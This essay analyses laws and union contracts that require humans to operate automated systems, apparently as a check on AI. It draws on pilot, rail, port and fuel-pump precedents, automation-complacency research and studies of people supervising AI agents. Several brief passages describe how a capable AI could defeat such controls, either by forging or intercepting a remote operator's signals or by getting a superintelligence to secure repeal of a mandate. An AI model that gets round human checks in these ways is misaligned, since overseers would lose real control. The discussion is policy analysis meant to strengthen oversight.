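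In a study that EASA commissioned and published in 2025, a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre could not show that one pilot in a present-day cockpit would be as safe as two. A lone pilot might fall asleep or fall ill, or make a mistake, with no colleague there to notice. A pilot woken in an emergency needs time to become fully alert. Toilet breaks are also a problem. The finding applies to today's cockpits, so a manufacturer with a better one can still try to show that a single pilot is as safe.

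Pilots campaigned throughout, the European Cockpit Association under the slogan "One Means None" and the American union, the Air Line Pilots Association, under "Safety Starts with Two". In 2023 the two joined forces with the international pilots' federation. In 2018 the House of Representatives had passed a bill that included research into single-pilot cargo aircraft. Congress left that clause out of the final act after the American union lobbied against it.

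Pilots want to protect their jobs as well as lives, and both motives give them reason to defend crew requirements. Yet the same union lost an earlier fight to keep a third crew member in the cockpit. From the late 1940s, American rules required airliners above 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In the mid-1960s the regulator began basing the requirement on workload instead of weight. The union kept demanding a third crew member for new jets until 1981, when a presidential task force, whose verdict it had agreed to accept, concluded that two pilots could safely fly the next generation. Computers took over the monitoring, and manufacturers stopped building airliners with a flight engineer's seat.

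### Attended fuel pumps

In 1949 Irving Reingold opened a filling station in Hackensack, New Jersey, where drivers pumped their own fuel and paid about three cents less a gallon. Rival owners persuaded the legislature to ban self-service that year. In 1951 the state's supreme court upheld the ban, and Oregon passed its own. Both states cited the danger of fire, though self-service later became normal in the rest of the country.

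New Jersey still bans self-service gasoline. Governor Jon Corzine suggested a trial of self-service in 2006 but dropped it after complaints. Station owners had once demanded the ban, but in 2022 their association, facing a staff shortage, backed a bill to let stations offer both full service and self-service. The president of the state senate opposed the bill, and it failed. A Rutgers-Eagleton poll that year found that 73% of residents preferred to have someone else pump their fuel.

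Oregon voters rejected self-service gasoline in 1982, but legislators later gradually weakened the state's ban. They allowed self-service at night in thinly populated counties from 2016, then around the clock in many of them from 2018. The state fire marshal suspended the ban early in the Covid-19 pandemic and again during later emergencies. Each exception gave more drivers experience pumping their own gas and made it harder to argue that self-service was a fire risk. In August 2023 Governor Tina Kotek signed a law that lets stations throughout the state open up to half their pumps to self-service. In the more populous counties, they must still staff at least as many pumps as they leave unattended, and they may not charge extra for the attendant.

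### What protected the rules

Each of these rules bound all of a firm's competitors. Filling stations compete locally, since few drivers will cross a state to save a few cents. New Jersey also had low fuel taxes until 2016, which kept its prices below its neighbours' and hid the cost of the attendants. Airlines compete across borders, but every large airline on a route carries at least two pilots, so the industry is sheltered in the sense used here. Railway unions and dockworkers have sought similar rules in industries where the rules do not reach every competitor.

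A rule also needs organised supporters. Pilots have a union, a licence that takes years to earn and passengers who share their unease. New Jersey's fuel attendants had little organisation of their own, and their rule survived because customers liked it and a senior politician was willing to block the bill. Such support is a fragile basis for requiring human operators at substations, which most voters never see.

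Penalties mattered less than one might expect. An airline that flew with one pilot would risk its operating certificate, and therefore its business, but New Jersey enforces its ban on self-service gasoline with fines of a few hundred dollars at most. Those fines are enough because a station cannot offer self-service without customers knowing about it. A missing pilot would be almost as obvious to the cabin crew. A data hall could much more easily hide that it sent its technicians home at night.

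Exceptions undid Oregon's rule, and the flight engineer rule ended when the regulator changed the test it applied. In both cases firms asked for a change and eventually got one, without defying the law. This suggests that a mandate's defenders should worry about legislators and regulators at least as much as about firms that cheat.

### If the machine is better at the whole job

One objection is that none of the surviving rules has been tested against a machine that does the whole job better than a person. An autopilot can fly the cruise, but EASA's researchers could not rely on it to cover for a sleeping pilot. A self-service pump shifts the attendant's work to the customer rather than automating it. The flight engineer comes closest to being a worker whose whole job a machine could do better, and that post disappeared.

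The stated reason for requiring a flight engineer was safety, as it is for the second pilot. A rule justified this way lasts only as long as the person makes the system safer. A mandate meant to keep AI dependent on people has a different purpose, which survives even if the operator is slower and makes more mistakes. Legislators who justified such a mandate as accident prevention would give their opponents the argument for repeal. New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline shows that voters can keep a rule for decades after other states have undercut its safety case, but it is evidence only about a rule that costs a few cents a gallon.

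Lee also considers which decisions to leave to people. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems able to act for themselves would outcompete those that wait for a human to carry out their advice. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), Lee replied that this confuses tactical decisions with strategic ones. A self-driving car can't ask permission for each turn of the wheel, but it loses nothing by letting the passenger choose the destination.

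Some readers of Understanding AI were not persuaded. One pointed out that teams of a human and a chess program beat programs alone for a while after Deep Blue, but no longer come close. Another imagined an army of 1,000 robots fighting an army of 1,000 robots plus one man. If the man only picks the hill to attack and doesn't micromanage, he may not be much of a handicap. Lee replied that strategic decisions rarely need to be quick and often depend on a choice between competing values, which people will want to make themselves.

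For infrastructure, this favours putting the human chokepoint at a slow step, such as the grid operator's confirmation before a line goes back into service, which can often wait a few minutes. Competitors would gain little by breaking a mandate confined to such steps, although it would keep people in fewer posts.

The case for human-operation mandates is much stronger before superintelligence exists, when AI can run a substation but cannot yet persuade a legislature to repeal them. A superintelligent system could get even a well-placed rule changed. Aguirre compares a person controlling such a system to a fern controlling General Motors. The company's bylaws might require it to do what the fern wants, but he asks how long it would be before someone rewrote them. A staffing law would be just as vulnerable, which is why Aguirre would stop superintelligence from being built at all.

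## The case that humans will stay on paper only

A staffing law can stay in force and still fail if the person it requires approves whatever the software proposes. People who take the third view of human-operation mandates think this is the most likely outcome. They expect companies to fill the posts and inspectors to find the right names on the roster, but they think the people in those posts will be operators in name only.

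### What automation leaves the operator to do

The classic account of how a skilled operator becomes a nominal one is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge looked at process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

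Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the plant, and both fade without use. After years of watching, an experienced operator may swing the process back and forth around its target like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person called in by an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned in the manual era, which later generations of operators would never acquire.

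Laboratory studies have shown that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and the operator has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers often made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". NERC lists logs among the evidence of compliance for North American grid operators.

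A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see how that judgement can be a reliable check. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task", and hiring better operators would not change that.

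### An experiment with an unreliable monitor

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies. Ten years later Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured the effect in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

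After about 20 minutes, the people with consistent software had largely stopped checking it. They caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while the people whose software varied caught 82%. When people only had to watch the gauges, they caught the faults very well with either kind of software.

People stopped looking when the system was consistently reliable, which is what engineers aim for, and a second task competed for their attention. Companies add such a task when they give an operator more machines to supervise.

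*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. The review found much the same for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. A mandate that requires only a certificate and a training course therefore does not solve the problem.

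### People supervising AI agents

Recent studies mostly concern AI agents that write software or carry out office tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained defects that produced no error message. The participants would have looked busy and confident to an inspector. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

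The human did somewhat better in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), which recorded who made and who caught each error in three experiments. The human caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors, but often spotted results that made no physical sense, while the agents tended to find problems in code and logs. A person who catches a different kind of error is worth having even if they catch few.

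Speed is a separate difficulty. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported incidents, found that as agents act more independently, they often return control to people only after the important action has begun or finished. In 54 of 60 such cases, people got a late chance to intervene or none. The collection contains only failures, so it cannot show how often supervisors step in successfully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that checking finished outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people would have to supervise while the agent works. On a power grid, an operator would have to follow the switching as it happens, and the switching would have to be slow enough for a person to keep up.

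A person may also make the same mistakes as the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, models the chance that a flaw escapes both the system that produced it and the checker. This chance is the flaw rate times the checker's miss rate if the two fail independently, and it is higher by the covariance of their failures if they tend to fail on the same cases. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent checker.

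Suppose software proposes a dangerous switching operation 1% of the time, and an operator working from the raw readings misses one dangerous proposal in ten. Then one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. If the operator reads the software's explanation first and misses six in ten, six operations in 1,000 go wrong. Ghanem would measure this effect by dividing the checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. Here the ratio is six, and a ratio of one would mean the checks were independent.

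However, studies cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that web and office agents did better with a person involved than alone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or pure theory, and none of these studies tested an AI running a substation. They give good reason to expect a supervisor of capable AI to miss most of its errors, but much weaker reason to think the supervisor will be useless.

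### Who takes the blame

Firms may want to keep a nominal operator even without a law, because someone has to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest person in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure that person had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room couldn't measure the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, though managers had skimped on maintenance and designers had left out a direct indicator of the water level.

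In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Elish predicted that the safety driver, who had been looking down, would bear much of the blame. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A firm in an industry exposed to competition has a reason to remove an operator who slows the machines, but much less reason to remove one who approves everything, costs one salary and shields the company from lawsuits. The cheapest response to a mandate may be to comply with it and leave the operator powerless.

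Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, finds a similar effect in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies assume. In his view, the policies then make things worse, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts a system.

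If Green is right, a weak mandate could be worse than none. A legislature worried about unstaffed control rooms might relax once the law required a person in each, and approve automation it would otherwise have blocked. The counter-argument is that a weak mandate keeps the post, the union and the training college in existence, and that strengthening an existing job is easier than recreating one that has gone, but only while the people in the job still know how to do it.

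### Workers with earpieces

Cotra and Lee discussed a version of this in physical work. Cotra imagined people wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them, so that they supply manual labor but no expertise. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Cotra found it plausible that a few thousand such workers could support millions of robots, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, since every remote mine and telephone pole needs someone nearby. He hoped people wouldn't accept the arrangement.

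These workers would satisfy a mandate under most wordings. A technician who replaces a pump on an AI's instructions performs a physical step that would not happen without a human. In that sense the human chokepoint is real, and if everyone died the pump would stay broken. The technician no longer understands the repair but keeps the power to refuse, because the work still needs human hands.

A clerk who confirms an AI's commands on a screen is easier to remove than a technician who does physical work. A software update could eliminate the confirmation step overnight, whereas replacing the technician takes a robot. A mandate meant to prevent extinction should therefore favor keeping people in physical jobs, even if they are badly informed, over keeping well-informed people who only approve commands.

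The technician's leverage is still limited. If the AI supplies all the knowledge, any able-bodied person can replace a striker the next morning, and no worker can tell what the repair is for. Bainbridge remarked that if an operator only passes on instructions, acting as a transducer (a device that converts one signal into another), a computer could activate a more reliable transducer instead. Once such a device existed, an employer would ask why the law still required a person.

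### How six laws define the person

The wording of the law determines which of these people qualifies as the operator. Few such laws yet cover physical infrastructure, so the closest models are laws on driverless vehicles and automated decisions.

| Law | Where the person must be | Machines or cases per person | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, driverless vehicles | Nowhere; a company can be the operator | No limit | Nothing |
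| Germany, technical supervisor | Not necessarily in the vehicle | No fixed limit | Approve manoeuvres and shut the vehicle down |
| Britain, user-in-charge | In the vehicle, in reach of the controls | One vehicle | Take over when the vehicle asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not specified | No limit | Understand, override and stop the system |
| EU data protection law | Not specified | No limit | Change the decision |
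| California, SB 947 | Not specified | No limit | Verify the case for discipline or dismissal |

A law can define "operator" so that no human has to do the job, as Texas has done for automated vehicles. Under a 2017 law, the owner of an engaged automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator for the purpose of traffic law, even if the owner is not present, and the system counts as licensed. A 2025 act required state authorisation for companies that run driverless vehicles commercially, but it did not restore the need for a human driver. Under a similar definition, a power company could count as the operator of a plant with nobody in it.

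Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise a manoeuvre when it gets stuck. The detailed rules, as issued in 2022, required the supervisor to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. But the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and, if it would endanger people, reject it and stop safely.

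Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the strictest rule on location. A user-in-charge sits in the vehicle, in a position to control it, while the system drives. That person cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must respond to a takeover request. The act also allows journeys with no user-in-charge, for which a licensed company takes responsibility. A firm that finds it too expensive to have a user-in-charge can apply to run journeys without one.

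Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes furthest in requiring that overseers be able to do their job. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard an output and press a stop button. The article requires two people to confirm a match only in remote biometric identification, and sets no staffing ratio for other uses. It requires that oversight be possible, but an operator can have a stop button and never have time to decide whether to press it. In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody has explained who the overseer should be or how to enforce the rule. She cites a report that several contractors hired to grade an OpenAI model's answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

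Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect them. Adding a person to the decision takes it outside the article, so firms have an incentive to add one. In 2018 guidance, regulators said that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

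In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges gave more weight to what determined the outcome than to who formally decided. Under that test, a control room operator who approves nearly everything would count as absent. Nobody has applied the test to control rooms, and the right not to be subject to automated decisions belongs to the person affected, who would be hard to identify when the decision concerns a substation.

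California's SB 947, signed in 2026, covers only the discipline and dismissal of workers. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they use one, a person must oversee and verify the decision, and the employer must tell the worker. The state's labour commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law. When Khan surveyed the bill in August, it required the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker. This is the kind of independence Ghanem describes, because the reviewer forms a view from different material. Khan also found that some American health bills drop the duty to disclose AI use once any human has reviewed a document, and warned that even a cursory look can become "an escape clause".

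### Assistants in another country

Most of these laws don't specify which country the person must work in. In February 2026 an executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company, told a US Senate hearing that some of the people who help its cars when they get into difficulty work in the Philippines. Waymo then said it had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly 43 cars, and that around half of the assistants were abroad. The assistants answer questions from a car's software, for example about a road closure it can't interpret. They don't drive the car, and the software determines how to use their answers.

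Senators worried about security and American jobs, but jurisdiction matters more for a human-operation mandate. A regulator in Phoenix cannot easily question an assistant in Manila after an accident, withdraw their licence or protect them from an employer who punishes refusals. A foreign government might also cut the link or order its residents to stop work. Shipping regulators face a similar question about masters who command vessels from shore.

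Teleoperation has another weakness, which applies even within one country. A remotely operated crane moves when it receives a signal, whether or not a person sent it. A capable AI might forge or intercept the operator's signals, and the company would have no physical reason to keep the operator. Human involvement is harder to fake when somebody must do the work by hand, such as turning a bolt.

### From one operator per crane to one per 20

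Most of the jobs a mandate protects could disappear without any change to the statute. Suppose a port has 20 cranes, and the law states that "each crane shall be under the supervision of a certified operator able to stop it at any time". At first an operator sits in every cab. Staffing one cab around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness, so the port employs 100 operators.

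The port then moves the operators to screens in an office. Each still supervises one crane and can stop it, so the port complies with the law. Next, software takes over routine lifts and the operators handle the difficult ones. They are now idle for most of the shift, so the manager gives each of them four cranes, and later 20. Every crane still has a certified supervisor with a stop button, but the port employs five operators instead of 100.

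The operator on duty is now responsible for 20 cranes, each making 25 lifts an hour. That is 500 lifts an hour, or about one every seven seconds, which is too many for anyone to examine. If each crane requests help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, the operator is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, and the port can truthfully report that every request gets an answer. But if a gale causes all 20 cranes to request help at once, the last request waits 38 minutes.

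The operators have also become easier to replace. A strike by 100 trained people stops the port, but five managers with certificates could cover for five strikers. Across a country's ports, the cranes would depend on 95% fewer people, while compliance reports would still show a certified supervisor for every crane.

Regulators cannot use studies of AI accuracy alone to set a minimum level of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A safe ratio of people to machines therefore depends on the system, and may change each time the supplier updates it.

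### What stronger wording costs

A legislature can close these gaps in the text of the law, for example by requiring operators to be on site. That would rule out the office abroad and make the message harder to forge. The cost depends on the site. If an operator costs $100,000 a year, a post staffed around the clock costs about $500,000 a year. That is a small expense for a large power station, but a utility with 500 unstaffed substations would pay $250 million a year and would question the need for it. The requirement would also put people back in dangerous places that teleoperation let them leave.

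A cap on machines per person preserves the number of workers. In the port, a limit of four cranes per operator would mean 25 operators instead of five. But it would also give engineers a reason to run 20 cranes from one controller and call them a single machine. A per-person cap on lifts per hour, or on megawatts, is harder to evade. Any fixed cap also becomes more expensive as the machines improve, and the industry will ask for a higher one at every review.

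Requiring operators to pass tests of manual control addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Doing so for one hour in eight, at 70% of the machine's speed, would lose the plant just under 4% of its output, plus the cost of the extra mistakes. Simulators are cheaper but cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen. Examiners could deliberately introduce errors and count how many the operator catches, as Ghanem proposes, though Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system that fails artificially often. Some operators would welcome the practice. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

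The power to refuse is the hardest to write into a rule. SB 1011, the California utilities bill now on the inactive file, would have given workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance targets that might push workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Without such a ban, an operator who refuses ten recommendations a week and is right about one will look like the worst performer on the shift. Another California bill, AB 2575, would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which reduces the incentive to use them to take the blame for its failures.

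An operator's right to refuse exists only on paper unless refusing stops the machine. The machine must wait for consent and do nothing if none comes, so a sick or striking operator can delay the operation of a power line. Governments will want exceptions for such cases, and each exception makes the operator less necessary. Operators will also sometimes refuse when the machine is right. At Three Mile Island, the crew used their authority to overrule an automatic safety system and turned off the pumps that were cooling the reactor.

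## Which firms gain most from breaking the rule

Economists usually model lawbreaking as a calculation, and the same calculation works for a human-operation mandate. A company gains by running a site without its required operators if

yearly gain > yearly chance of detection × penalty

The penalty includes fines, legal costs and whatever the company would lose if a regulator suspended or withdrew its licence. The condition leaves out managers who obey the law because it is the law. It also treats a company as indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss.

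### Wages and hours

A company that breaks the rule saves wages and gets extra output from working faster or on a larger scale. A site with $10 billion in annual revenue might have ten posts, each staffed around the clock by five people. At $200,000 a person, the posts would cost $10 million a year, or 0.1% of revenue. A 1% rise in output would be worth $100 million, ten times as much.

The site earns enough to cover its $10 million annual payroll in about nine hours. If waiting for people stops the site for longer than that over a year, the waiting costs more than the payroll.

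These figures are illustrative, but the revenue is realistic for a large AI data centre. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity. That is about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so a site earning $10 billion a year would need about three quarters of a gigawatt. Most of the contracted capacity did not exist yet, and OpenAI might never pay the full amount.

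With a 10% chance of detection each year, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter a company that wanted only to save on wages, and $1 billion to deter one that wanted the extra output. No regulator is likely to levy a fine that large over a staffing rule, but closing the site could cost the company as much. At $27 million of revenue a day, a four-day closure would cost more than $100 million, and a closure of just over five weeks would cost more than $1 billion.

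American grid rules allow fines of more than $1.5 million a day for each violation, which could add up to over $550 million for a year-long breach. Actual penalties are usually much smaller. One of the largest under those rules, in 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations of security standards. At a 10% chance of detection, a $10 million penalty deters only gains below $1 million a year, the cost of staffing one post.

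Managers may give more weight to saving on labour than to running faster. Rohde (2026) points out in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that labour is one of the most visible costs on a balance sheet. Cutting it therefore improves the accounts quickly, and a company might remove operators to save a trivial sum even where nobody has shown that the site would run faster without them.

Lawmakers can remove most of the output gain from breaking the rule by requiring a person only at steps that can wait, as the grid operator's confirmation often can. A moderate penalty is then enough. If the law requires a person at a step that holds up the whole site, the penalty has to be about ten times larger.

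### Train crews

American railways have opposed crew rules for more than a century, mostly in public. In the early twentieth century many states passed full-crew laws, which set a minimum number of workers for each train. The railways challenged Arkansas's laws in the Supreme Court several times and lost, the last time in 1968. They did better with voters, who repealed California's law in 1964 and Washington's in 1966 through ballot measures the railways backed. The railways also negotiated with the unions, often paying workers to accept smaller crews.

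Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which the Eleventh Circuit appeals court upheld the current federal rule. The two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and handles anything unusual.

No federal rule required a conductor, but the largest railways mostly kept two people aboard because their union contracts required it. In 2014, members of the conductors' union at BNSF, one of those railways, voted down a deal that would have let an engineer work alone on many routes, supported by a "master conductor" who was not on the train.

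The pressure for a federal rule came from an accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in July 2013, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state crew-size laws.

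In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal. The FRA had gone from proposing a minimum crew of two to imposing a maximum of one, according to the opinion quoted in FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*. The agency restarted the rulemaking in 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour, and adopted a rule in April 2024.

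Until then, as METRO Magazine reported, a railway could start running one-person trains without assessing the risks or even telling the FRA. The 2024 rule requires two people by default but allows many exceptions:

- Small and regional railways may keep one-person operations that were at least two years old when the rule took effect. They may also start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, after notifying the FRA.
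- The largest railways, and any railway that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, need the FRA's approval. They must show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two.
- The rule does not cover trains that an operator drives by remote control.

Six railways and two trade associations sued, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them two to one. The majority accepted that the FRA had no firm statistics, but held that an agency may act before accidents happen when they are rare and catastrophic. That holding would help anyone drafting a human-operation mandate, because the mandate would have to apply before any disaster had shown the need for it.

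On 25 September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that railway groups had asked all the 11th Circuit's judges to rehear the case. The FRA rule has been in effect since June 2024.

Congress may also put the requirement into statute, so that a future administration could not withdraw it on its own. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to amend a highway bill with a rail safety measure that requires two-person crews (Bloomberg Law, *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel*, 2026). Nehls, a Republican, had offered the amendment (Nehls, *Railway Safety Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee then approved the whole bill 62 to 2, but according to Roll Call (2026), the rail measure could cost the bill support on the House floor.

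Trump's position had changed since 2019. His administration defended the 2024 rule in court, and BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, thanked it. Bloomberg Law linked his support for the House measure to an effort to win union votes in the midterm elections. If railway workers had mattered less to the elections, the rule might have had no defender in Washington.

### A rule that officially costs almost nothing

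The FRA estimated that the 2024 rule would cost $6.6 million nationwide over ten years, or about $660,000 a year. Companies do not usually spend years in court over such a sum. The estimate covers equipment, paperwork and risk assessments, but not wages. The FRA reasoned that a railway with two people on its trains would have no new costs, and that one wanting to use a single person could apply for approval.

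By contrast, the agency's highest estimate for the 2016 proposal, $27.7 million, included some wages. The majority found that wages came to only $2 million after exemptions, too little to explain most of the fall, and called the railways' larger claims speculative. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the judges discounted the lost savings partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews.

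Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, thought it absurd to require more labour while ignoring its cost. The FRA's lawyer had said at the hearing, when asked about approvals, that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

The railways may have had the savings on conductors' pay in mind. If, for example, a large railway employs 5,000 conductors at $150,000 each, running trains without them would save $750 million a year, more than a thousand times the official estimate of the rule's annual cost to all railways. The saving would be smaller if the railway moved some conductors to jobs on the ground, but even a tenth of it would justify a great deal of litigation.

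Almost all of this gain is saved wages. A conductor rarely slows a train down, and may speed it up when something breaks. Several commenters on the rule described conductors separating a stopped train to let traffic, including an ambulance, through a blocked crossing. In their evidence, the railways stressed the danger of a labour-cost disadvantage if trucks became automated. The rule does not bind trucking companies, so railways are exposed to competition in the sense used here.

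Secretly running trains without a conductor would make little sense for railroads. A conductor who works 200 trips a year at $150,000 costs $750 a trip. The ordinary maximum fine for a rail safety violation was roughly $36,000 in 2025. If the regulator fined each train separately, leaving the conductor behind would save money only if fewer than about one trip in 50 led to a fine. The engineer and the union would know about every such trip.

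Opponents of the rule have a serious safety argument. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have run safely and that nobody has substantial data showing the need for two. The FRA agreed in 2019, and its evidence in 2024 was largely the same. In 2024 the FRA cited longer trains and a rising share of accidents caused by human error, but Branch objected that it had linked neither to crew size. A mandate whose stated purpose was to keep people necessary would not need such data, but the FRA could not adopt one for that reason alone because its power covers only railway safety.

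### Dockworkers and automated cranes

At ports on the American East and Gulf coasts, a contract limits automation. The dockworkers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), negotiates it with the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators.

In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) called off contract talks, saying that an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without ILA workers, in breach of the existing agreement. APM Terminals, the operator, said it was complying with the contract. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers walked out in the union's first coast-wide strike since 1977.

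The dockworkers returned to work after three days with an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years. The union and employers postponed the harder question of automation until January 2025, and in the meantime Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the dockworkers. The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline, and ILA members ratified it in February with almost 99% of the vote.

The contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, subject to job protections. According to press accounts, they must hire more dockworkers when they add semi-automated cranes.

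The ban's wording protects human chokepoints less than it seems to. A crane that stacks containers by itself and needs a remote operator only for the last few feet still has some human interaction. The job guarantees protect the number of workers better than the ban does, because a terminal that buys more machines must also hire more people.

It is uncertain how much terminals would gain by breaking the contract. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If that is right, terminals would gain mainly by saving on wages, as railways would. The deal that protected the jobs also raised union members' pay, so terminals would now save more for each job they cut.

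A terminal that broke the contract would face a grievance and perhaps another strike, which would stop all its revenue. The dockworkers who would detect the breach would also impose the penalty. No state inspector has both that knowledge and that power. But the union has that power only while it can stop the port, so a terminal that could run without dockworkers would have much less to fear from a walkout.

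East Coast terminals also compete with ports where employers have more freedom to automate. On the West Coast, a different union accepted employers' right to automate in its 2008 contract, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since done so. Importers can send some Asian cargo to either coast, or through Canada or Mexico. So far this competition has not ended the ILA's limits on automation, perhaps because automation has not made the other ports much cheaper to use.

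### Which firms would defect first

Four things affect whether a company would break a human-operation mandate: how exposed it is to competitors the rule doesn't cover, how much output it would gain, how easily others could see the breach, and whether it depends on a licence. The table uses these to rank six kinds of firm from most to least likely to break the mandate. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured it.

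| Firm | Exposure to competition | Main gain from removing people | Who would notice | Licence or contract at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | High, worldwide | Output | Few people beyond its own staff | Building and environmental permits |
| Chip plant | High, worldwide | Output | Few people beyond its own staff | Environmental permits, sometimes subsidies |
| Container port | Medium, from other coasts | Wages | Dockworkers and truck drivers | Port lease and union contract |
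| Freight railway | Medium, from trucks | Wages | Engineers, unions, the public | Federal safety rules |
| Grid control room | Low, usually a regional monopoly | Wages | Auditors reading staff records | Grid reliability standards |
| Nuclear power station | Low to medium | Wages | Inspectors based at the site | Operating licence |

Data centres gain most from breaking the rule because every condition favours it. Their customers can buy computing almost anywhere, outsiders can't see when a technician is missing, and in most places they have no operating licence that a regulator could withdraw over staffing. Most data centres still need their technicians, so they will be tempted only when robots can do the repairs. Chip plants are similar, but they employ far more people, any of whom might report a breach.

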